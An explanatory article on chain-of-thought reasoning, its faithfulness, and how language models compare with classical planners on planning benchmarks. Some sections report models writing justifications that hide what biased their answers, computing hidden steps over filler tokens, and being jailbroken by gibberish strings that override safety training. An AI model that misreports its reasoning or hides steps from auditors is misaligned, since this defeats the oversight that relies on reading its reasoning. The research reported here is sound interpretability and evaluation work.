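| About n² | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time |

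P includes Horn satisfiability but probably not planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete, so even polynomially long chains would not solve every planning problem.

In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that models can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, some problems cannot be solved with any constant multiple of r(n) tokens, but can be solved if r(n) is raised to any power above 1, for example from n to n^1.01. Merrill and Sabharwal's result already implied that some problems can be solved with r(n)^9 tokens but not with r(n). To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues supposed that raising the exponent slightly added nothing. By padding inputs with meaningless symbols, they showed that the next small rise would then add nothing either, and so on up to the ninth power, which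 contradicts the earlier result.

These results assume the best possible parameters, and nobody has proved that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider running a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² passes would be a million. Their construction also uses idealised attention, a slightly altered normalisation step and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. The growing precision may matter less than it seems, because Li and colleagues, as summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), showed that chains of thought also let networks with fixed precision solve inherently serial problems.

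### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. By their count, a transformer performs about N²·d operations to process N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of operations doesn't depend on how hard the question is. On their system, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters always used 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt. Their theorem states that if a prompt of length N contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, where n is smaller than N, the model will unavoidably hallucinate. As proof they cite Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem, which states that some problems can be solved in a longer time but not in a shorter one.

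They expect reasoning models to have the same limitation, because each additional token still adds only the same bounded amount of computation, and many tasks require far more tokens than a model is allowed to write.

The argument from computation per token applies only when the model must answer in one pass, and in that case the limit on serial rounds is usually stricter. A model that writes a chain of thought of T tokens runs T passes, so its total computation grows with T. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve a problem that takes n³ Turing-machine steps by writing on the order of n³ tokens. An ordinary processor also does a bounded amount of work in each cycle and solves larger problems by running for more cycles.

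One of Sikka and Sikka's examples, matrix multiplication, also fails by their own count of operations. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. But a prompt that writes out both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their formula a single pass performs at least 4n⁴·d operations, more than the task needs. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some hard problems exist when inputs can grow without limit, so it can't show that a model will fail on a particular task of a particular size. Correct answers can't count as evidence against their claim, because Sikka and Sikka classify an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination.

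Their point about token budgets is sound. One of their tasks is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens to choose from and k = 20, there are more than a million strings, far too many for the 65,536 tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro could use on each planning task. The theorem by Le and colleagues implies that some problems need more tokens than the budget allows, whatever formula sets it. However, any program given this task would also have to print more than a million strings. Language models are at a disadvantage mainly because each step takes them much more computation.

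### Mazes with correct and swapped search traces

The theorems concern what transformers could do with a chain of thought, so experiments are needed to show what trained models do with one. It is difficult to decide whether a chain written in ordinary English is valid. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to write out records of A* searches in a notation with an exact meaning.

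The researchers generated mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each either free or a wall, and ran A* on them. Its heuristic was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. Whenever A* added a cell to its list of open states or finished examining one, the program wrote a line with the cell's coordinates, g and h. These lines together form a trace. Each training example consisted of a maze, its trace and the path that A* found. The models had about 380 million parameters and the architecture of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 model, but started with random parameters and learned only from these examples.

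A checking program then replayed each trace a model wrote for a new maze, keeping its own lists of open and examined cells. It rejected the trace if, for example, the model explored a wall, examined a cell that was not on the open list, or gave a final path different from the one the trace led to.

Valmeekam and colleagues made a second set of training data in which each maze came with the trace of another maze. Each maze still had its correct path, but the search trace between them was unrelated to either. A third set contained no traces. All the models trained on 500,000 mazes, and the table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which they produced a valid path. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first algorithms generate mazes without loops. A drunkard's walk produces open caves, and the last kind has randomly placed walls.

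| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

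Training with traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10 per cent to about 80 per cent, and traces of the wrong mazes helped as much as correct ones. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the wrong-maze traces helped far more than the correct ones. Repeating the training with different initial parameters gave the same ranking. The models trained on wrong-maze traces never wrote a valid trace.

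Valmeekam and colleagues trained further models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped traces. The models solved 64.7 per cent of new Wilson mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8 per cent with half and 60.0 per cent with three quarters. Accuracy was higher when all the traces were correct or all were swapped. The researchers conclude that a consistent pattern in the traces helps a model, whether or not the traces mean anything.

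Reinforcement learning on the final path made correct answers less likely to follow a valid trace, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the answer. For the model trained on random walls with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

The length of a trace was also a poor guide to the difficulty of mazes unlike those used in training. The model trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces on such mazes when A* needed longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. On 100 grids with no maze between start and goal, where A* needs very little search, the model found a correct path only 5 times and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

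### What the maze results leave open

Valmeekam and colleagues describe a pronounced lack of correlation between valid traces and correct paths, but their figures for the model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls suggest a closer connection. Over all 5,000 test mazes, the model wrote 1,986 traces without an error, and about 97 per cent of these came with a correct path, compared with about 10 per cent of the other 3,014. Part of this difference arises because the checker also counts a trace as wrong when the path doesn't match it, which happened in 336 cases. Even if all of these are counted as valid traces followed by wrong paths, at least 83 per cent of valid traces led to a correct path. Hard mazes may cause errors in both trace and path, so the figures don't prove that the model read the path off the trace, but they do show that its answer was usually wrong when its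 search was wrong.

The swapping experiment also does not show whether a model trained on correct traces relies on them, because a model trained on swapped traces learns that their content is useless and has to find the path some other way. Finding out would require changing a trace while the model trained on correct traces is writing it, then checking whether the path changes.

Solving mazes may also not require written steps. The prompt contains the whole map, and a network can search it largely in parallel by merging sets of reachable cells. In a further test that supports this explanation, Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. Without any traces, it solved 99.7 per cent of new ones, though they note that it may have seen maze problems before.

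In this larger model, training on correct traces gave higher accuracy than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze. The difference was small on Wilson mazes (100.0 against 98.0 per cent) but large on depth-first mazes (99.3 against 76.6) and drunkard's-walk caves (53.4 against 38.1). Swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces on depth-first mazes and much worse in the caves. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with those of the small models. Training on swapped traces still raised accuracy far above the untrained model's, but so did training on paths alone. The advantage of correct traces on the harder loop-free mazes is evidence that their content helped.

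### Dots instead of words

If traces of the wrong maze can help, perhaps any text can. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to write strings of dots before answering algorithmic problems, and found that the dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

A filler dot carries no information to the next pass, but it gives the model another position at which to compute. The passes over a row of dots could all run at the same time, since the model doesn't need the result of one to know that the next token is a dot. Dots therefore add parallel computation without adding successive steps. A problem that needs a long series of dependent steps should still require tokens that record the intermediate results.

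Some of the 2024 experiments fit this account. When the training data mixed dots with chains whose steps depended on the particular problem, models answering after dots performed at baseline on problems of lengths 12 and 14. One model exceeded 95 per cent at length 10, but it still reached 93.0 per cent with only a tenth of the dots, so it made little use of them.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that much larger models perform computation over filler tokens, either dots or counting sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", on problems with several steps. The model's internal activity at these positions encoded intermediate results and affected the answer, and an automatic procedure could recover these results from the activity. An auditor with access to the internal activity could therefore find steps that don't appear in the output.

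### How much the answer depends on the text

Another way to test a chain of thought is to interfere with it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains off after each sentence and had the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same from some sentence on, the rest of the chain probably justifies an answer the model had already settled on. They note that such after-the-fact reasoning can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and that a chain can mislead even when it does affect the answer.

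How much a model's answer depends on the written steps varies with the question. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models already held a strong belief about the answer, they mostly gave the same answer with or without a chain of thought. A test on easy questions will therefore tend to make the steps look unnecessary. But chains that misrepresented the model's reasoning were more common on questions where its belief was weak, so greater dependence on the steps doesn't make them more trustworthy.

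Quanta Magazine reports that a 2025 study at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading openly available reasoning models on benchmark mathematics questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer, and removing half of them hardly reduced performance.

A step can look useless for different reasons. Suppose a model works out that x = 7 and later checks the calculation. Removing either step alone may change nothing because the other still supplies the value. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) deals with this by measuring each step twice. The necessity effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer when the step is altered and the surrounding text is intact. The sufficiency effect is the same change when the surrounding text has been altered as well. The score is the average of their absolute values,

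TTS = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|).

In an invented example, altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 with the surrounding text intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 without that text. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, which average to a score of 0.21, whereas a score near zero would indicate that the step is decorative. Removing the step from an otherwise intact chain would have suggested that it hardly mattered.

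Researchers also test whether the written steps reveal what influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, though it may give a plausible argument each time. Among 15 leading models of the time, they found patterns suggesting that the wording of the question had biased the answer and that the model then wrote a justification without mentioning the bias. Inconsistent recall of the facts could produce similar contradictions, but they argue that several lines of evidence point to rationalisation, although they did not trace the process inside the networks.

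Such a result shows that a chain can be a poor report of why a model answered as it did, but not that the model would have done as well without the chain. A student may need to write out the arithmetic to get a sum right, even if the written work doesn't mention that the student copied a figure from a neighbour.

### Whether to call it reasoning

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that training models to write chains of thought improves their accuracy, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. Her last point is consistent with the study of open models, but she doesn't claim that the whole chain can be removed.

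Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further. They accept that the tokens improve results and that some passages may be meaningful, but argue that nobody should rely on their being meaningful. The maze experiments are a large part of their evidence. They also report that Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than after training on correct ones. When DeepSeek retrained an early version of its R1 model to stop mixing English and Chinese in its traces, the model's accuracy fell. In a user study, people who saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the answer more, whether or not the answer was right.

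As an alternative they suggest, explicitly as speculation, that the tokens act as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text PA that makes success more likely:

P(model solves T, given T and PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone).

Training would then teach the model to find such text for each task, and the text need not make sense to people. Gibberish strings that cause models to ignore their safety training show that unreadable additions to a prompt can have strong effects. But the formula also holds when PA is a correct intermediate result, such as the state of the blocks after the first move. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the model using the text to calculate its answer, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

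Kambhampati and colleagues also object that when a model writes "aha", its next pass differs from the last only by that token, so the word can't mark a sudden change of internal state. They add that no theory causally connects the meaning of the tokens with the solution. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is such a theory for one possible transformer. Each of its tokens also adds only one item to the text, yet the machine's later steps depend on what the tokens record. Evidence is still missing on how far trained models work in a similar way. The advantage of correct traces in Qwen3-8B, the failure of dots to replace problem-dependent chains, and the steps that do affect answers in open reasoning models suggest that they do to some extent.

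Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous mathematical problem, in May 2026 reasons as a human would, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another of its models. The company has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Outside researchers can't settle the matter by repeating the experiments on the commercial models, because cutting, altering or replacing steps requires access to the original text.

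## Producing a plan, measured against classical planners

A validator can check a finished plan without anyone interpreting the chain of thought behind it. Researchers have tested language models this way since 2022. Early models failed most of the tasks, but the best models of 2026 solve about as many as the best classical planners. Language models have done much worse on tests of the separate skills that planning involves.

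### From PlanBench to o1

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a prominent early test, in 2022. Its tasks include writing a plan, predicting the result of carrying one out and checking a given plan. Most of them come from Blocksworld, planning researchers' name for the blocks problem, and its variants. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, the actions and relations have new names unrelated to blocks. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but it can mislead a language model that relies on training text about stacking blocks.

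In 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8 per cent of PlanBench's 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks. Its accuracy fell sharply on obfuscated tasks and on tasks that needed longer plans, so the high score was weak evidence that o1 had a general method for planning. The 600 tasks had also been public for two years, so they might have been in its training data.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used harder tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, similar in size to those in the competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan a classical planner found for one of them has 1,194 actions.

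Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked each plan, and valid plans of any length counted. For comparison, the researchers ran the first search of LAMA, a strong satisficing planner. That search stops as soon as it finds a plan.

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and the planner LAMA solved 204. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155. The revised version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026), added the two top scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 245 and the planner Scorpion Maidu with 234.

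The table gives the results of the 2025 version by domain, each out of 45 tasks. "Obfuscated" means the researchers replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string.

| Domain | What the plan must achieve | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks into given towers | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
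| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers and transmit the data | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
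| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| All | | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall but did well in different domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA across Childsnack and Spanner, and 49 fewer across five other domains.

GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved 15. Spanner probably suits language models because one simple rule solves it. In the usual version, the worker can't turn back on the way to the gate and each spanner works only once, so the worker should pick up every spanner they pass. Planners that use delete relaxation, such as LAMA, miss this because in the relaxed problem a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for all the nuts.

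In Rovers, by contrast, where plans must coordinate up to 29 rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks, GPT-5 solved 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6. LAMA also solved all 45 Miconic tasks, ten more than GPT-5. Miconic needs no clever search, since a lift can fetch the passengers one at a time, but the plans can be long. The longest one LAMA found has 1,438 actions. The language models did produce several valid plans of more than 500 actions across the eight domains.

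### The same tasks under random names

When the names in the tasks were obfuscated, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 instead of 157, so both evidently made use of the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped much less, from 245 to 231. Renaming does not affect the planners, and Scorpion Maidu solved 234, slightly more than Gemini.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell by only nine because it solved 32 fewer tasks in four domains but 23 more in the other four, including seven more in Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues found that it wrote many more reasoning tokens for the obfuscated tasks it solved than for the ordinary ones. The extra reasoning may have made up for the missing names, and in some domains more than made up for them. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the model attempted each task only once.

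Replacing names with random strings leaves the structure of a domain intact. In the common PDDL version of Blocksworld, for example, two actions involve one object, two involve a pair of objects, and each action has another that undoes it. A model that has read many descriptions of Blocksworld may recognise this pattern, translate the random strings back into blocks and use a method it already knows. Success on obfuscated tasks is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't depend on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it could plan in a domain nobody had written about, because all eight domains come from a public competition.

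### How firm the lead is

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a lead of about three percentage points. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of this difference is roughly the square root of the number of tasks that only one of the two solved. GPT-5 and LAMA differed on at least 99 tasks. If the same is true of Gemini and Scorpion Maidu, the standard error is about 10, and a lead of 11 is not reliable evidence that Gemini is better. The models also had only one attempt each, so the study doesn't measure how much their totals would vary between runs.

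The choice of domains matters at least as much. Without Spanner, LAMA would have beaten GPT-5 by 189 tasks to 160. The domains come from a competition track for planners that learn from example tasks, and a different selection could easily reverse a narrow result. The best language models were far behind strong planners a year or two earlier, but the study supports the broader conclusion that they now solve about as many of these tasks.

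Counting valid plans also leaves out some of what a classical planner offers. A complete planner can prove that a task has no plan, whereas a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. VAL can detect a model's invalid plans but can't produce valid ones to replace them. The count also doesn't reflect plan length, so it can't show how the models compare with optimal planners.

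### What the plans cost

GPT-5 answered every prompt within 30 minutes, the planners' time limit for each task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered within 10. But the models ran on far more hardware than the planners, which used a single processor core. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100 and the DeepSeek-R1 experiments about $9. If these sums cover both versions of all 360 tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per attempt and 28 cents per valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues call language models orders of magnitude less efficient than planners and state that they do not claim the models can replace planners.

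An equal budget could have helped the planners, for example by letting several work on the same task at once. They often fail on different tasks, so together they would probably have solved more than Scorpion Maidu alone. But giving a single planner more time might have added few solutions, because search spaces grow so quickly.

The comparison also leaves out the human work of writing the domain model, because the language models and the classical planners both received a finished PDDL description. The experiments did not test how well the language models plan from an informal description.

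### Eight questions about a planning task

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM Research that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, tests the skills that a planner combines separately from one another. It has 1,040 questions, ten for each of eight tasks in each of 13 domains. The model reads a description in English and has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list. For example, if asked what changes when a package goes into a truck, it must list every fact that becomes true and every fact that becomes false.

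Programs check the answers, sometimes by running a search. To test whether a fact is a landmark, the checker alters the task so that a plan succeeds only if it never makes that fact true. If a planner proves that the altered task has no solution, the fact is a landmark.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 15 models. GPT-4o is an older model without reasoning training, and GPT OSS 120B is an openly available OpenAI reasoning model.

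| Task | Required answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | All the facts an action makes true and all those it makes false | 78 | 89 | 79 |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | 55 | 80 | 78 |
| Validation | The position of the first impossible action in a sequence | 62 | 26 | 70 |
| Justification | The plan with one or two needless actions removed | 54 | 46 | 5 |
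| Applicability | Every action that is possible now, and no others | 25 | 44 | 0 |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "none" | 32 | 66 | 68 |
| Landmarks | A fact that every plan must make true on the way, or "none" | 29 | 56 | 49 |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible, or "none" | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the largest models are still far from reasoning reliably about planning. No model exceeded 44 per cent on the applicability task, which a simple loop over all the actions solves. On action reachability, more than half of o1-preview's 16 correct answers were "none", and four others said only that a block can't be stacked on or taken off itself.

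Some of the low scores reflect the rules of the test. An applicability answer with one missing action counts as wrong. Partial credit for incomplete lists without invented actions would raise o1-preview's score from 44 to 57 per cent. On validation, 86 per cent of its wrong answers were off by exactly one position, and accepting those would raise its score from 26 to about 90 per cent. However, some answers were too early and others too late, so a different way of numbering the steps can't explain all the errors. On justification, Llama 3.1 405B sometimes wrote a valid shorter plan but received no credit because it hadn't simply deleted actions from the original.

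The limit on answer length probably also lowered the reasoning models' scores. Most models could write at most 1,000 tokens and the GPT OSS models 4,000, but reasoning models often need far more. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 per cent on applicability, while DeepSeek V3, which has no comparable reasoning training, scored 21 per cent. This gap is more likely to come from the limit, or from trouble extracting an answer from a long text, than from a real loss of ability. The reasoning models' scores are therefore best read as lower bounds.

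### One planning ability or two

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a Monash University study published in July 2026, tests whether scores on the eight tasks differ because the tasks depend on different abilities or only because some are harder than others. The researchers gave the ACPBench Hard questions to 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered directly, after a chain of thought or, where this worked, using files to keep track of a search.

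The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty bⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88 per cent chance. With two abilities, strength in one might make up for weakness in the other, in which case the formula adds them:

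pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂ − dⱼ), where dⱼ is the question's difficulty.

Or a correct answer might require both, in which case it multiplies two probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

If a model has abilities of 3 and −1 and all the difficulties are zero, the additive formula gives it an 88 per cent chance. The product gives 0.95 × 0.27, or about 26 per cent, because the weak ability limits the result.

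The researchers fitted versions with one to four abilities. The version that multiplied two abilities did best on two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. It predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent for a single ability. The version that added two abilities predicted no better than a single ability. The evidence favours two abilities that can't replace each other, but a single ability accounts for most of the answers.

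The researchers call one of them operational reasoning, or reasoning about single steps, and applicability, progression and validation depend mainly on it. The other is structural enumeration, or reasoning about the whole state space, and reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mainly on it. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size and with a chain of thought. Structural enumeration hardly changed with size and was slightly lower with a chain of thought.

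Larger models could still score higher on questions about reachability. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest, scored 57 per cent on reachability and 54 per cent on landmarks, compared with an average of 29 per cent on both across the models. The product formula can attribute such gains to operational reasoning, because these questions also require some of it. The action reachability results are little help in judging improvement, because almost every model scored near zero.

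### What the models know and what they can use

A model might fail a question because it has not worked out the answer, or because it has the relevant information but does not use it. To separate these cases, the Monash researchers asked the Qwen3.5 models whether proposed answers were valid. They also trained a simple classifier to predict validity from the models' hidden states, the numbers passed between layers. The classifier was right in 66 per cent of cases and the models in 50 per cent. In 32 per cent of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong.

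The gap was widest for progression, where the classifier reached 88 per cent. For landmarks and action reachability it reached only about 58 per cent, so the hidden states seem to contain less usable information about what can be reached. But the classifier learned from examples with known answers and may have picked up regularities that the models never use, so its success does not prove that a model "knew" an answer.

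In another experiment, the researchers used a planner to find all the reachable facts or actions and put this missing information in the prompt. They also had the model write a program to explore the state space. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B in per cent, with the tasks ordered by their difficulty on structural enumeration.

| Task | Chain of thought | With the complete list | With its own program |
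|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 93.1 | 94.6 | 55.4 |
| Progression | 76.2 | 74.6 | 13.1 |
| Reachability | 56.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 52.3 | 22.3 |
| Applicability | 39.2 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| Action reachability | 6.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

On reachability, the complete list raised accuracy by 13 points. A false list lowered it by about 23 points compared with no list, and irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the model was using the list's content. The researchers conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one. Their results support this only for reachability, because the list did not help with landmarks and barely helped with action reachability. Even on reachability, where any fact missing from a complete list is a correct answer, the model with the list was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so it evidently has trouble using the information as well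 as finding it.

The researchers tested only openly available models with at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the latest commercial models, partly because of cost, and accept that larger models might reason differently about the state space.

### Planning space missions with code

The tests described so far gave the models little or no help from software. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, on space-mission planning. It reported that the agents fell far short of specialised solvers. The revised version, *AstroAgentBench* (2026), includes newer models and reaches a more favourable conclusion.

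The benchmark has seven kinds of problem, such as scheduling a satellite's photographs or placing relay satellites. An agent gets the mission files, a checking program, software libraries and two hours on eight processor cores, and has to write and run its own planning code. A separate check then scores each valid plan by its value to the mission and gives invalid plans zero. The table compares the highest average among five agent systems with the best results from specialised solvers.

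| Problem | Best agent system | Best solver results |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Earth observation | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Covering regions of the Earth | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Designing a relay network | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Designing satellites' repeat visits | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Scheduling ground antennas (SatNet) | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Selecting photographs (SPOT-5) | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Taking pairs of images for 3D views | 68.9 | 96.1 |

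Agents beat the solvers on average in four of the seven, but no single system did so in all four. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software beat the solvers in three. Each average covers only five cases, and Wang and colleagues caution that the solver results have not been proven optimal.

A valid plan could also score close to zero. Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans in all 35 cases but averaged 0.25 points on paired images, because its photographs often did not form usable pairs. Unclear documentation contributed to some of the failures on this problem. The successful agents typically wrote a simulation of the satellites, compared it with the checker and corrected it where the two disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 did not call the checker in any of its five regional-coverage runs, which averaged 21 points. The results therefore measure a language model together with its tools and how it uses them, and much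 of the search took place in ordinary code.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic results comes from which models were tested. On the same 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved fewer than a tenth as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kokel and colleagues tested no models from 2026, and the Monash researchers tested only fairly small models.

The tasks also have different requirements. To write a plan, a model needs only one suitable action at each step, which a simple rule can often supply. Someone building a tower of blocks doesn't first list every possible move. A model can thus write a valid plan of several hundred actions and still fail the applicability questions in ACPBench Hard, which require the full list. A complete planner needs that list too, because an omitted move might be the only one that leads to the goal. To answer reachability questions,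 a model must identify what no sequence of actions can achieve, and finding one successful sequence doesn't show that.

The input format had a smaller effect. Corrêa and colleagues supplied PDDL, while ACPBench Hard normally uses English. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files, DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39 to 47 per cent. They note that anyone who has those files may do better with a classical planner. Strict scoring and tight limits on answer length also lowered some results, especially those of reasoning models.

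None of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 on ACPBench Hard while letting them reason at sufficient length. Such a test could show whether models that write plans about as successfully as the best planners are still weak at judging what is reachable.

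## Carrying out long sequences of steps without error

A validator rejects a plan of five hundred actions if even one is wrong. A language model can fail such a test because it finds no workable plan, or because it makes a mistake while following a correct method. To study these mistakes separately, researchers use tasks with a known procedure, so that the model only has to carry it out.

### A procedure with no decisions left

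The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. A recursive program of a few lines solves it. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

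The program makes all these moves without error. A person can do the same, without looking ahead, by following a simpler rule. On every other move, the person shifts the smallest disk one peg further round, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To have an even chance of solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in the minimum 1,023 moves, a model needs about 99.93 per cent accuracy on each move.

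| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,023 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.003% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 36% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning against language models in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. He argued that if every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length, so this method must fail on long tasks.

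Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, name two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself. Either assumption can fail. If a model makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent, and the number of steps it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 to 693. If half of a model's runs are flawless and the other half have 98 per cent accuracy per step, its average accuracy is 99 per cent, but it completes 100 steps in 57 per cent of runs, rather than the 37 per cent expected under constant, independent accuracy, because the errors are concentrated in half the runs.

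Sinha and colleagues also use the formula for a more optimistic argument. Solved for length, it says that a model succeeds with probability s on tasks of about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

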